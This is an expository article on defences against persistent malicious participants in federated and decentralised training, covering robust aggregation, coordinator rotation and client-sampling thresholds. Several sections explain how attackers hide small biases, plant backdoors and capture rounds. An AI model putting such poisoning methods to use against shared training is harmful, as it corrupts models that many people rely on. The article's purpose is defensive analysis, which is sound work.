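# Defences against persistent malicious participants in federated and decentralised machine learning

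## How shared training works and where a malicious participant can act

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data held by many participants, without gathering the data in one place. The participants may be phones, hospitals or volunteers with spare computers. Each participant computes a change to the model from its own data, and the system merges these changes into a shared model over repeated rounds. In the standard arrangement, a central server merges the changes. In decentralised learning, the participants merge them among themselves without a server.

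Anyone who can improve a shared model can also damage it. A malicious participant that stays for many training cycles can do so little damage in each contribution that none looks wrong on its own. Some defences against persistent attackers change who takes part and who holds which role, by drawing contributors at random or by replacing committees, coordinators and neighbours. Others check participants' work, keep a record of their conduct and remove offenders. Understanding what these defences can achieve requires knowing how a training cycle runs and which roles a malicious participant might hold in it.

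### One round of federated averaging

Most work in the field starts from federated averaging, an algorithm that McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. At the start of each training round, the server picks a random fraction of the participants (called clients when there is a server) and sends them the current model, a long list of numerical parameters.

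Each selected client then trains the model on its own data. It splits the data into small batches and, for each batch, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the model's error on that batch. That direction comes from the gradient, the vector of slopes of the error with respect to the parameters. After one or more passes through its data, the client returns either the whole retrained model or only the difference from the model it received. That difference, or a gradient sent on its own, is called an update.

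The server averages what comes back, giving more weight to clients with more data:

new model = Σ (nₖ / n) · (model from client k)

Here nₖ is the number of training examples that client k holds, and n is the total across the clients included in the average. The server never sees the data, so it has to rely on the nₖ that each client reports. The server then sends out the new model, and the next round begins.

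McMahan and colleagues selected a random fraction of clients for efficiency rather than security, because adding clients beyond a certain point brought diminishing returns. They left clients that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their work and noted that participants must still place some trust in the server.

### Training without a server

In the decentralised algorithm of Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, every participant, here called a node, keeps its own copy of the model and has links to a few neighbours. A round has three steps. The node computes a gradient on its own data. It fetches its neighbours' models and takes a weighted average of them and its own. Then it moves that average one step along its own gradient. In symbols, with xᵢ for node i's model, gᵢ for its gradient and γ for the step length:

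new xᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ − γ gᵢ

The weight Wᵢⱼ sets how much node j can affect node i, and it is zero where the two have no link. Although no node communicates with the whole network, the nodes' copies of the model gradually become more alike. This design was attractive because of its speed. A server has to handle traffic from all n clients, whereas the busiest node in a sparse network handles traffic only from its neighbours. On slow networks, Lian and colleagues measured training up to ten times faster than with a server.

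Another way to do without a server is to have a small committee act in its place. *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which the results are written to a blockchain, a shared ledger that participants cannot secretly rewrite. Nodes fetch the latest model from the blockchain, train it, and send their updates to the committee, whose members do no training in that round. Each member scores every update by measuring its accuracy on the member's own data. The median score decides whether the update goes onto the blockchain. Once enough updates have been accepted, the committee combines them into the next model and a new committee takes over.

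Other ledger designs rely on a wider vote. According to the survey *Blockchain-empowered Federated Learning* (2024), a consensus protocol chooses which node writes the next block, and the block is accepted if a majority of nodes validate it.

### What one bad value does to an average

A Byzantine participant is one that may depart from the protocol in any way, through malice or malfunction. The term comes from work on fault tolerance in distributed computing. Researchers usually assume the worst case, in which Byzantine participants know what the honest ones have computed and can coordinate with each other.

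Suppose the model has a single parameter and four clients send updates for it. Three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, whose mean is 1.0. The fourth is Byzantine and sends 100, which raises the mean to 25.75. This client can set the mean to any value v by sending 4v − 3. The median, the midpoint between the two middle values, is 1.05. If the Byzantine client sent −100 instead, the median would be 0.95.

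Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no update rule based on a linear combination of the workers' vectors tolerates even one Byzantine worker, so changing the weights in the average does not help. The usual remedy is robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Four such rules are common.

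The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the submitted values for each parameter. The trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, discards a fixed number of the largest and smallest, and averages the rest. In the example, it discards 0.9 and 100 and returns 1.05.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which compares whole updates. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the closest other updates, then outputs the single update with the smallest total, which here is 1.0.

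*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) introduced centred clipping. The method measures each update's distance from a reference point, which by default is the previous round's result. It pulls any update beyond a set radius back to that radius, then averages all the updates. With a reference of 1.0 and a radius of 0.2, the attacker's 100 is reduced to 1.2 and the result is 1.05.

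Most of these results are slightly wrong, though none is far off, and the attacker partly controls the direction of the error. A small error can build up if the attacker repeats it over many rounds.

To compare rules, researchers need a measure of how far off a rule can be. The common one goes back to Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. In words, a rule is robust if its distance from the honest participants' average never exceeds a fixed multiple of the spread among the honest updates themselves. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, apply it to federated averaging with a robust rule in place of the mean. Let A be the rule, n the number of updates, and b the largest number of them that may be Byzantine, with b below n/2. For a set S of updates, write m(S) for their mean. Then A is (n, b, κ)-robust if, for any updates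 w₁, …, wₙ and every set S of n − b of them,

‖A(w₁, …, wₙ) − m(S)‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖wᵢ − m(S)‖²

where the sum runs over the updates in S. The condition covers every set of that size because the rule has no means of knowing which participants are honest. In the example, the honest updates have a variance of about 0.0067 and the median's squared error is 0.0025, a ratio of roughly 0.4. For the mean the ratio is above 90,000 and grows without limit as the attacker's number grows. (κ has to cover the worst possible inputs, so a single example can only put a floor under it.)

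Smaller κ is better, but it cannot reach zero if any participant may be Byzantine. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah and colleagues) showed that no rule can achieve a κ below b/(n − 2b), which is 0.125 with 10 Byzantine participants in 100 and 2 with 40. The popular rules have much higher values. For 10 Byzantine participants in 100, bounds derived in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) put Krum's best possible κ between about 1.2 and 6.6. MultiKrum averages the updates with the lowest Krum totals instead of choosing one. When it averages 90 of the 100, the same bounds put its best possible κ between 0.5 and 2.6. Practitioners had long preferred MultiKrum, but *Byzantine Machine Learning* gave the first proof that it is robust.

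### Honest participants who look like outliers

The criterion measures error relative to the spread of the honest updates, so a wider spread weakens the guarantee. The spread is often wide in federated learning because each client's data can be unusual. A phone's data reflects one user's habits, and McMahan and colleagues expected that a single client's data would not be representative of the population. Such data is called heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed).

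The same four clients could all be honest. Three again send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, while the fourth, whose user writes in a different language from the others, sends 3.0. The true average is now 1.5, but the median is still 1.05, as it was when the fourth client was an attacker who sent 100. A rule based only on the numbers cannot distinguish the two cases, so data that few participants hold can drop out of the model.

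Theoretical work measures this difficulty with G², an upper limit on the average squared distance between an honest participant's gradient and the honest mean gradient. *Fixing by Mixing*, by Allouah and colleagues, proved that gradient descent with a robust rule reaches a point where the squared gradient of the honest participants' loss is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks as training goes on. A gradient of zero would mean that the model had settled, but the 4κG² term remains however long training lasts. Some such remainder is unavoidable, because earlier work had shown that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (b/n)G².

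Their proposal, nearest neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of its n − b closest updates before the robust rule runs. This reduces the remainder to the best achievable order but does not remove it. If all participants draw on the same data, G is zero and the remainder disappears, but this also removes one of the main reasons to use federated learning.

### Five positions for a malicious participant

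Robust aggregation deals only with bad updates. Participants in shared training also have other jobs, each of which gives a malicious participant different ways to misbehave.

A contributor submits updates, and a malicious one can send any vector or compute its update correctly from data it has tampered with. If the aggregation rule is a plain mean, the harm this can do in a round has no limit. A robust rule limits the harm, and κ describes that limit.

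In training without a server, participants exchange models directly with their neighbours, so no single party sees all the messages a malicious participant sends. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) considers an adversary that can send different models to different nodes in the same round. On a fixed, sparse network, an attacker between two groups of honest nodes can do more harm than one at the edge. El Mrini and colleagues point out that the guarantees of existing methods for such networks depend on how the honest nodes are connected. These methods need a graph that stays connected when any 2b − 1 nodes are removed, where b is the number of attackers, so with 10 attackers every node needs at least 20 neighbours. Where the links change over time, a malicious participant can also lie about them. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic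 Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) criticises earlier work on changing networks for ignoring participants that hide honest neighbours or invent connections.

Committee members decide what happens to other participants' updates. The design of Li and colleagues uses the median of the members' scores, so dishonest members have little influence while they hold less than half the seats. If more than half the members collude, they control which updates enter the model, and can admit harmful updates and mark down honest ones.

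The coordinator is the most powerful of the five. It selects the clients, combines their updates and keeps the model. Li and colleagues note that a malicious coordinator can use these powers to skew the model by favouring some clients, poison it outright, or extract private information from the updates. A robust aggregation rule offers no protection against a malicious coordinator, because the coordinator runs the rule.

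Some systems divide the coordinator's job among the participants. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021) designed a protocol for volunteers who do not trust each other, in which each of n participants combines one n-th of the parameters. Each participant therefore acts as the coordinator for its own share, and can return a false result for it.

The same protocol relies on checkers, participants who recompute someone else's work and report discrepancies. A malicious checker can let an accomplice's false work pass or accuse an honest participant to try to get them expelled. Gorbunov and colleagues class such an accusation as an attack on reputation and treat it as seriously as a false gradient. The protocol bans the accuser when an accusation proves groundless.

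### Degradation and backdoors

Attackers also have different goals. Some try to make the model worse, which lowers accuracy for everyone, so the operators can at least tell that something is wrong.

Others want to plant a backdoor. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) defines a backdoored model as one that behaves normally on ordinary inputs but produces the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. The attacker therefore wants a high success rate on triggered inputs without reducing accuracy on the rest. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) showed that controlling 8 of the 80,000 participants in a word-prediction task was enough to make the model give the attacker's output on half of the backdoor inputs.

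Backdoors weaken several of the protections described so far. The (n, b, κ) criterion limits how far a combined update can deviate from the honest average, but not how a permitted deviation affects a few selected inputs. Karimireddy and colleagues do not count backdoors among the attacks their guarantees cover and call them an open challenge, especially where data is heterogeneous. A committee that scores updates by their accuracy on ordinary data can also miss backdoors, because a well-made backdoor does not change that accuracy.

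## Why a participant that stays can do more harm, and what replacing it changes

Robust aggregation leaves a small error in most rounds. If an attacker always pushes in the same direction, these errors add up over hundreds or thousands of rounds and can move the model a long way.

### How a small bias overtakes the noise

Suppose ten workers train a model with a single parameter, and the server takes the plain mean of their reports. Each honest report equals the true gradient plus random noise with standard deviation σ, independent across workers and rounds. One worker is malicious and adds 0.3σ to its otherwise honest report. Suppose also that the loss is so flat in this region that the honest gradients do not counteract the model's drift.

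Nobody could spot this in a single round. If the noise follows a bell curve, an honest report misses the true gradient by more than 0.3σ about three times in four. The attacker moves the mean of the ten reports by 0.03σ, while the noise in that mean has a standard deviation of σ/√10, or about 0.32σ. Over T rounds, however, the shifts all add up, whereas the noise partly cancels:

drift after T rounds = 0.03σ · T

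noise after T rounds = (σ/√10) · √T

The drift equals the noise when √T is about 10.5, so it overtakes the noise after about 111 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the drift is 30σ and the noise is 10σ. If the attacker had left after 100 rounds, the drift would have stopped at 3σ, slightly less than the noise at that point.

A server that kept a separate running total for each worker could detect the attacker sooner. After 100 rounds, the attacker's total is off by 30σ, while the noise in any one worker's total is 10σ. The attacker therefore stands out by three standard deviations when the model has drifted by less than one. The attacker's bias grows with the number of rounds, T, while the noise grows only with √T. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence based on this difference.

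They also tested rules that keep no such record. Ten workers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Four of the workers colluded to shift their reports by 0.3 standard deviations, the largest shift that stayed within the normal spread. Honest workers alone would have reached an accuracy of 91.7%. Under the attack, the coordinate-wise median and Krum both ended at about 21%. Krum is not designed to withstand four attackers among ten, but it reached only 22% with three. The method with per-worker totals reached about 92%.

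### What a rule cannot learn without knowing who sent what

The flat loss in the example is a simplification. Usually the honest gradients pull the model back towards the best point, and the drift stops where this pull balances the bias. If the loss is a parabola with curvature μ, a constant bias b holds the model at a distance b/μ from the best point, where the loss is b²/(2μ) above its minimum.

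According to *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024), malicious workers can hide a bias b of the order of σ√δ in each round, where δ is the fraction of workers that are malicious. Substituting this for b gives an excess loss of the order of δσ²/μ.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a large class of rules cannot guarantee anything better. Their Theorem II concerns permutation-invariant algorithms, those whose output stays the same if someone shuffles the reports among the workers in every round. Every memoryless rule belongs to this class, because a worker's label carries no information unless the server can connect it to earlier rounds. For any such algorithm there is a training problem on which

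E[f(xₜ)] − f(x*) ≥ c · δσ²/μ

f is the loss, xₜ is the algorithm's output after t rounds, and x* is the best possible model. E denotes the average over the randomness in training, and c is a fixed positive constant. σ² is the limit on the variance of an honest gradient, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Neither t nor the total number of workers appears on the right-hand side, so training longer does not remove the error, and neither does adding workers if the malicious fraction stays the same. As μ approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, as the drift did in the flat example.

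The proof describes two training problems that produce the same reports. In the first, every worker is honest but the noise is lopsided. At parameter value x, a worker usually reports μx, but with probability δ/6 it reports a much lower value, μx − σ/√(δ/6). These rare reports reflect the data, so they shift the minimum to σ√(δ/6)/μ. In the second problem, honest workers always report μx, and the minimum is at zero. In each round, as many malicious workers send the low value as would have sent it by chance in the first problem.

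With 600 workers, 60 of them malicious, the server receives about ten low reports a round in either case. In the honest problem these come from different workers each time, while in the other they always come from the same 60. A rule that doesn't take into account who sent each report can't distinguish the two problems, so it misses the minimum of at least one.

The imitation works only if there are enough malicious workers to supply the low reports in every round, so the theorem requires δn ≥ 4(1 + log t), where δn is the number of malicious workers. That means at least 23 malicious workers for 100 rounds of training and at least 32 for 1,000. The theorem therefore does not cover one attacker among ten, or the four among ten in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The proof needs this condition, but small groups of attackers can do damage without meeting it, as the failure of the memoryless rules in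 that experiment shows.

A defence can use history and still be subject to the theorem. Centred clipping uses the previous round's result but does not track which worker sent which report. Karimireddy and colleagues found that its accuracy also dropped significantly under this kind of attack, and they combine it with momentum, a running average of each worker's own gradients.

Because the bound contains σ², another remedy is for honest workers to reduce the noise that hides the bias by averaging over larger batches of data. Dorfman and colleagues calculate that each batch would have to grow in proportion to the number of rounds T, so each worker would compute on the order of T² gradients in all. For 1,000 rounds, that is about a million gradients per worker instead of a thousand.

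### Three changes that are easy to confuse

If staying is what makes a small bias dangerous, replacing participants looks like an obvious response. But "replacement" can refer to three different changes:

- **Who is present.** The server draws different clients, or nodes join and leave.
- **Who holds a role.** The participants are the same, but another one becomes the coordinator or joins the committee.
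- **Who is malicious.** An attacker takes over a machine that used to be honest, or loses control of one.

Defenders can change which participants are present and what roles they have. Changes in which participants are malicious are outside the defenders' control and make defence harder.

Karimireddy and colleagues address this last case in their Remark 3. Rules that track individual workers can avoid the bound in Theorem II only because the malicious workers stay the same. If a different set of workers may be malicious in every round, the bound applies to all algorithms and none can converge to the optimum. In the example with 600 workers, the low reports would then come from changing workers in both problems, and even a perfect record of who sent what would not distinguish the two. Remark 3 also applies when an attacker can return under a new name whenever it likes, because this is equivalent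 from the server's side. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance to prevent such returns. The remark does not count against drawing new clients or rotating the coordinator, since neither turns an honest worker into a malicious one.

Dorfman and colleagues studied a malicious set that changes only occasionally, assuming that all workers draw on the same data and that their noise has a hard upper limit. Their method collects several gradients from each worker per round, on average a number that grows with log T, where T is the number of rounds. It keeps no record of workers between rounds, so only changes during a round do harm. The method can withstand on the order of √T rounds with such changes, with almost no loss in convergence rate. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 100 rounds out of 10,000. This does not contradict Remark 3, in which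 the malicious set can change with every gradient.

Defences with long memories work poorly under such changes. Dorfman and colleagues ran a test with 17 workers, eight of them malicious, and changed which eight were malicious at regular intervals. Momentum that averaged roughly each worker's last 100 gradients failed when the set changed every 100 rounds, while momentum over roughly the last ten still performed well with a change every 20 rounds. With a long memory, a worker's record still reflects its behaviour before the change, whether it has since turned honest or been corrupted. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that memoryless rules have an advantage here in theory, because they need only a limit on how many workers are malicious in each round, regardless of which workers those are.

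Research on distributed agreement suggests how many more nodes are needed when faults can move. *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults* (Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2016) considers nodes that each start with a number and exchange values until their numbers are close, much as nodes without a server average their models. If the same f nodes are faulty throughout, the algorithms it studies need more than 3f nodes in total. If the faults can move between rounds, up to f further nodes have only just recovered and may still hold corrupted values. A recovered node that knows its condition can stay silent for a round, and the total must then exceed 4f. If it doesn't know, it sends its corrupted value to every node, and the total must exceed 5f. In the harshest version, the fault leaves prepared messages behind, so the node misbehaves for one extra round and the total must exceed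 6f. For ten faults, that means at least 61 nodes, compared with 31 when the faults don't move.

### Drawing new clients does not by itself stop the drift

When the server changes only which clients are present, each client keeps its identity and the server can still keep records. But suppose the server draws ten clients at random each round from a pool of 100, of which ten are malicious. On average, one attacker takes part in each round. If all ten attackers add the same 0.3σ, the model still drifts by an average of 0.03σ a round, as it did with one attacker who never left. A larger pool reduces the drift only if the number of attackers does not grow in proportion.

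The evidence against each attacker, however, becomes weaker. In 100 rounds an attacker takes part about ten times, so its running total is off by 3σ against noise of about 3.2σ. That is less than one standard deviation, compared with three for the attacker that was present throughout, so none of the ten stands out. Because random selection spreads the same harm over more identities, a server that keeps a record of past rounds needs about ten times as many rounds to find them.

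When the server samples clients, the number of attackers also varies from round to round. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, point out that attackers can form a majority of the sampled clients even when they are a minority of the pool. Robust rules that use only the sampled clients' reports then fail immediately, however small the earlier errors were. How often this happens depends on the sample size.

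### Captured rounds under a fixed and a rotating coordinator

The effect of changing who holds a role must be calculated differently, because a malicious coordinator does not need to hide a small bias among honest reports. A round is captured if a malicious participant controls its outcome. In an example with ten participants, one of them malicious, and 100 rounds of training, the participants could draw one coordinator at random and keep it, pass the role round in a fixed order (round-robin), or draw again each round.

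| Choice of coordinator | Captured rounds out of 100 | Average | Chance of at least one | Longest unbroken run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, then fixed | 100 with probability 10%, otherwise none | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Round-robin | exactly 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| New draw each round | usually 4 to 16 | 10 | 99.997% | usually 1 or 2 |

The average is the same in all three cases. Rotation that ignores conduct cannot lower it, because the attacker's share of the turns stays at one in ten. Rotation replaces a small chance that the attacker captures every round with the certainty, or near certainty, that it captures a few. Long runs of captured rounds become very unlikely, even with random draws. *LinBFT* (2018), a proposal for blockchains with randomly chosen leaders, puts the chance of x malicious leaders in a row below 1/3ˣ if fewer than a third of the nodes are malicious.

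Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how harm grows with the number of captured rounds. If an attack needs 50 captured rounds, it has a 10% chance of success under a fixed coordinator and none under round-robin. If it needs only one, switching to round-robin raises the chance from 10% to 100%. Stealing private information from the updates can take only one round, and no later round can undo it.

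Rotation also helps when honest rounds repair the damage. Suppose every round first removes a fifth of the error already in the model, and each round with a malicious coordinator then adds one unit. A malicious coordinator that never leaves drives the error up to 5 units and keeps it there. Under round-robin, the error peaks at about 1.1 units and falls to 0.15 before the attacker's next turn. A fixed coordinator is malicious only one time in ten, so the average error is 0.5 units under both arrangements. Near a minimum, however, the loss grows with the square of the error, and the average squared error is 2.5 for the fixed coordinator and 0.34 for round-robin.

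A defender cannot count on honest updates to repair the model. These updates usually overwrite a backdoor once the attacker has gone, as *Neurotoxin* (2022) explains, but *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes one that lasted for more than 1,000 rounds.

The calculation so far assumes that the attacker cannot choose its machine. *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) distinguishes a static attacker, which must pick its machines before the protocol starts, from an adaptive one, which picks them while the protocol runs. An adaptive attacker that can take over one machine will wait to see which machine is the fixed coordinator and then capture almost all 100 rounds. The same attacker captures only ten rounds under round-robin. An attacker that can move from machine to machine can capture every round if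 it knows the order in advance, because it can take over each coordinator before its turn.

Designers of Byzantine consensus protocols, which let computers agree on the order of transactions, have faced the same choice. The review *Reaching Consensus in the Byzantine Empire* (2022) describes a weakness of protocols that keep one leader until others report a failure. A malicious leader can delay every transaction by slightly less than the time that would trigger a report, and stay in charge. The Spinning protocol therefore changes the leader after every batch of transactions. *Be Aware of Your Leaders* (2021) gives censorship as another reason to rotate leaders, since the next leader can propose a transaction that the last one refused.

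*Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) argues for keeping a stable leader. If the leader changes after every iteration, malicious leaders keep getting a turn, and the protocol may make progress in only one iteration out of two on average. The paper's improved design keeps a leader until the other nodes detect a fault, so every iteration makes progress once an honest leader is in charge. These results apply only partly to training. Consensus nodes check what a leader proposes, so a malicious leader mostly wastes time, whereas a malicious coordinator in federated averaging can overwrite the model in one turn because nobody checks its result.

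The comparison also changes if a trustworthy server is available. An attacker captures no rounds when a fixed, honest server coordinates them, so rotating the role among participants can only add captured rounds. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator*, Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues (2026) pass the role among five nodes. They acknowledge that this can give the role to an attacker, which a fixed server would never do. They rotate it because training stops if a fixed coordinator fails, and because everyone has to trust that coordinator for the whole run.

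## Drawing the contributing clients at random each round

Federated averaging usually draws clients uniformly at random, so every client in the pool has the same chance of selection in every round. If b of the n clients in the pool are malicious and the server draws a sample of n̂ clients, the sample contains n̂ · b/n malicious clients on average. The expected malicious share is therefore b/n, whatever the sample size.

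When clients are sampled at random, the share of malicious clients in a single round can differ from the average across rounds. Attackers capture a round when its sample contains more malicious clients than the robust rule can tolerate, and no rule can tolerate a sample in which half or more of the clients are malicious.

### How often a small sample goes wrong

The simplest case is n̂ = 1. With one update there is nothing to compare it with, so a malicious client that comes up in the draw controls the round. All T rounds are safe with probability

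(1 − b/n)^T

With 15 malicious clients among 150, this falls below one half after seven rounds. After 500 rounds it is roughly 1 in 10²³.

Drawing five clients makes each round much safer, because a median of five withstands two attackers and a draw from the same pool contains three or more only 0.73% of the time. Over 500 rounds, though, attackers would capture between three and four rounds on average, and the chance that they capture none is under 3%.

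The malicious share of a random sample tends to be closer to the pool's share when the sample is larger. If the pool's share is q, the standard deviation of the share in a sample of n̂ clients is about √(q(1 − q)/n̂), or slightly less when the pool is small. For a 10% share, that is about 13 percentage points with five clients and 5 with 26.

According to *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023), the only earlier analysis of client sampling under attack, by Data and Diggavi in 2021, avoided this problem by requiring each round's sample to be at least three times the total number of malicious clients. With 15 attackers, that means at least 45 clients a round. Dorfman and colleagues add that the error bound in the 2021 analysis contains a gradient-noise term that never vanishes, even when all clients draw on the same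 data.

### The sample size that FedRo needs

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah et al.) derives how large the sample has to be. Its algorithm, FedRo, is federated averaging with a robust rule in place of the mean. Each honest client in the sample takes K training steps before returning its update. The robust rule tolerates up to b̂ malicious updates, where b̂ is below n̂/2.

The guarantee holds only if no round's sample ever contains more than b̂ malicious clients. Let ε be the risk of failure that the operator accepts over the whole of training. Lemma 1 states that the risk is at most ε if b̂/n̂ is greater than b/n and

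n̂ ≥ ln(T/ε) / D(b̂/n̂, b/n)

where D(α, β) = α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution fits another. Here it measures how surprising a share α of malicious clients would be in a sample from a pool where the true share is β. It is zero when the two shares are equal and grows as they move apart.

The proof is short. The chance that one sample contains b̂ or more malicious clients is at most e^(−n̂D). Over T rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is at most T times as large. Requiring T · e^(−n̂D) ≤ ε and solving for n̂ gives the lemma. (If the server takes all n clients, no draw can go wrong and the condition is unnecessary.)

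Lemma 1 is awkward to use because n̂ appears on both sides. Lemma 2 removes the difficulty by letting b̂ be as large as possible, just under half the sample. A suitable b̂ then exists for every sample size from

n̂_th = ⌈ln(4T/ε) / D(1/2, b/n)⌉ + 2

where the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 150, b = 15, T = 500 and a 99% chance of success, D(1/2, 0.1) is 0.511 and ln(4T/ε) is 12.21. Their quotient is 23.9, which rounds up to 24, and adding 2 gives 26 clients. With 30 malicious clients instead of 15, D falls to 0.223 and the threshold rises to 57.

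The number of clients needed per round grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With 15 attackers in a pool of 150, training for 1,500 rounds needs 29 clients a round, and a million rounds would need 41. For a fixed malicious share, the size of the pool does not matter. The required sample grows sharply as that share approaches one half, because each extra client lowers the bound on the chance of a malicious majority by less. An extra client multiplies the bound by 0.6 at a 10% share, 0.8 at 20% and 0.98 at 40%.

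These thresholds are conservative. In a pool of 150 clients with 15 attackers, exact calculations show that sampling 15 or more clients per round keeps the risk of attackers making up at least half of any sample below 1% over 500 rounds. The formula requires 26. With 30 attackers, samples of 31 or more are enough, compared with the formula's 57. The formula gives higher thresholds because it relies on a bound that has to hold for pools of every size.

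Allouah and colleagues also proved a converse (Lemma 3), which shows that in a large pool, samples below a certain size cannot give the required confidence, whatever the value of b̂. The threshold is therefore correct up to a constant factor, but that factor is large. For 500 rounds and 99% confidence, the lemma rules out only samples of up to two clients when 10% of clients are malicious, and up to three when 20% are.

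### Why a larger sample helps only up to a point

Avoiding captured rounds is the minimum. FedRo's error also depends on how many malicious clients the rule has to tolerate. After long training, the squared gradient of the honest clients' loss is at most of the order of

κ · (σ²/K + G²)

where σ² is the noise in a single gradient, G² measures how much the honest clients' data differ, and κ is the robustness constant of the rule. For the best rules, κ is of the order of b̂/n̂.

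At the threshold of 26 clients, Allouah and colleagues set b̂ to 11, so the rule must tolerate a malicious share of 42% although only 10% of the pool is malicious. By the lower limit from *Fixing by Mixing*, κ is then at least 11/(26 − 22), or 2.75. If all 150 clients took part, the same limit would be 15/(150 − 30), or 0.125, so sampling makes the best possible guarantee 22 times weaker for the same pool of clients.

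As the sample grows, b̂/n̂ can move down towards b/n. Lemma 4 gives a size at which it is within a constant multiple of b/n:

n̂_opt = ⌈max{1/(1/2 − b/n)², 3/(b/n)} · ln(4T/ε)⌉ + 2

Known lower bounds on the error are also proportional to b/n, so adding clients beyond this size can reduce the lasting error by at most a constant factor. Without attackers, adding clients always reduces the leading error term, which shrinks as 1/√(n̂T).

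For 500 rounds and 99% confidence, the two formulas give these sample sizes:

| Malicious share of the pool | Enough for convergence | Enough for the best order of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3,664 |
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 40% | 601 | 1,223 |

If a formula gives more clients than the pool contains, the server has to take everyone. This happens for the best order of error in a pool of 150, with either 10% or 20% malicious. With 1,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, Allouah and colleagues point out that sampling a fifth of the pool is enough both to prevent a malicious majority and to reach the best order of error. In the 1% row, a few clients are enough to prevent a malicious majority, but getting b̂/n̂ anywhere near 1% takes a very large sample.

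More local training also helps, because the error contains σ² divided by K. A client that takes K steps sends back roughly the average of K gradients, which leaves less noise to disguise a malicious update. FedRo needs this noise reduction because it keeps no history of individual clients, who may rarely return when the pool is large.

### FedRo on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10

Allouah and colleagues tested whether training needs a minimum sample of clients, using FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided by writer so clients' data differ. They used 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, and trained a small image network for 500 rounds. The server combined updates by nearest neighbour mixing followed by a trimmed mean. They tried sample sizes from 1 to 56 in steps of five, and training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients.

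This is much closer to the exact count of 31 than to the formula's 57, but the boundary at 30 is only approximate. With the tolerance levels used in the test, the chance of at least one captured round in 500 is about 61% with 21 clients, 6% with 26 and 2% with 31, so failure is likely with 21 clients but already unlikely with 26.

The test was also designed to make any captured round as damaging as possible. In ordinary rounds the attackers reversed the sign of their updates, but when their number exceeded b̂ they set every parameter of the model to zero. A network of this type can hardly recover from that, because nearly all its gradients are then zero as well. The experiment therefore shows when captured rounds begin to occur, but gives little evidence of how much harm a captured round does under a less drastic attack.

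A further test used sample sizes based on the theory, with 15 malicious clients among 150. On FEMNIST, the server drew 26 clients a round for 500 rounds. On CIFAR-10, where all clients received similar data, it drew 29 a round for 1,500 rounds and tolerated 13 attackers. The attackers tried four methods: reversing the sign of their updates, sending a vector opposed to the honest mean, hiding a small shift within the honest spread, and copying an honest client so that its data counted too heavily. Allouah and colleagues present the results as learning curves in support of the theory, without a table of final accuracies. Increasing the number of local steps from 5 to 35 improved accuracy against the stronger attacks on both datasets, as the σ²/K term predicts.

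### Attackers who are always available

All this arithmetic assumes that the server draws from the whole pool with equal chances. In practice it can draw only from clients that respond, and an attacker can make sure that its clients always do. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give the expected malicious share among active clients as

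b·p_B / (b·p_B + (n − b)·p_H)

where p_B and p_H are the chances that a malicious and an honest client take part. Suppose 10% of the pool is malicious and always online, while honest clients are online a fifth of the time. The malicious share among available clients is then 36%, and FedRo's threshold for 500 rounds rises from 26 clients to 289. If honest clients are online only a tenth of the time, the attackers are in the majority and no sample size is safe.

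An attacker can also choose when to take part. Maric and Abbas describe attackers that join only when few honest clients are present, such as when a satellite link is down.

Maric and Abbas's simulations, in which all clients are equally likely to take part, show that rounds with few participants are vulnerable. With 200 clients, 30 of them malicious, and a 2% chance of taking part, a round has four participants on average. In more than 21% of rounds, at least 33% of the participants were malicious. The formula easily reproduces this figure, but the figure overstates the danger for a median, which fails at one half, because one attacker among three clients already counts as a violation. Maric and Abbas stress that a violation does not necessarily mean the model has failed.

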